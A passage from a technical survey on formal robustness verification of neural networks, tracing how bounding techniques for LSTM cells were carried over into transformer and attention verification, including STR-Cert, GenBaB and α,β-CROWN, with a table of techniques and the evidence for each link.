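Shi, Jin and colleagues attribute this measure of tightness to earlier work that includes the 2020 transformer verifier. So by 2024 LSTM verification was also borrowing from transformer verification, using a criterion from the transformer paper to help choose where to split the LSTM's state. On a feed-forward network with sine activations, splitting raised the share of verified instances from 4 to 60 per cent. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

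In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) verify LSTM cells and attention within the same network. They study programs that read text in photographs, such as number plates. In one design, the first stage straightens the image, a convolutional network extracts a sequence of features, and an LSTM processes the sequence. An LSTM decoder then produces one character at a time, using a softmax-weighted average of the features at each step.

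Verifying a network that combines LSTM layers with attention requires bounding both the gate products and the attention weights. Shao and colleagues do this with DeepPoly, a backward substitution method they describe as algorithmically equivalent to CROWN. For the LSTM parts, they build on an earlier extension of DeepPoly, apparently Prover, that also covered speech recognition. They verify a vision transformer within the same framework and test the designs on six datasets.

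They also improve the softmax bounds by using the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which the operation-by-operation rules ignore. In the two-position example, that constraint alone would rule out any weight above 1, as long as the other weight's lower bound is positive. No recurrent verifier had needed such a rule, because the gates of an LSTM do not have to sum to a fixed value.

The table sets out what became of each technique. The last column separates documented links from resemblances that a common ancestor could explain.

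| Technique in the recurrent work | In transformer verification | Outcome | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward substitution with a sign rule | Used between attention layers, with forward bounds inside them | Changed | Both branches took it from CROWN |
| A separate norm term for each perturbed frame | Same formula | Reused | Same formula and the word "frames", but no explicit credit |
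| An adversary who changes few frames | Keeps forward bounds cheap | Reused | The first transformer verifier cites POPQORN |
| Planes fitted to each gate product by gradient descent | A closed formula for $xy$ | Changed | The first transformer verifier cites POPQORN and rejects its method as inefficient |
| Joint planes for sigmoid times tanh | Separate rules for softmax steps and multiplications | Dropped | None needed for query-key products |
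| Recursion through hidden and cell states | General rule for adding coefficients in a graph | Changed | auto_LiRPA cites both verifiers |
| Zonotope products with a rectangle around the factors | Products that can use shared error terms | Changed | DeepZ is a common ancestor |
| Interval training against word substitutions | Works on an SST-2 transformer, no usable result on BERT | Reused | Both transformer studies cite Jia and colleagues |
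| Boxes and simplices around permitted words | Substitution limit applied to the final linear bound | Changed | auto_LiRPA cites both word-substitution papers |
| Ranking words by certified radius | Same idea, tested against sentiment labels | Reused | No explicit credit |
| Prover's planes for LSTM cells | Used beside softmax bounds in text recognition | Reused | STR-Cert cites an LSTM method that fits Prover |
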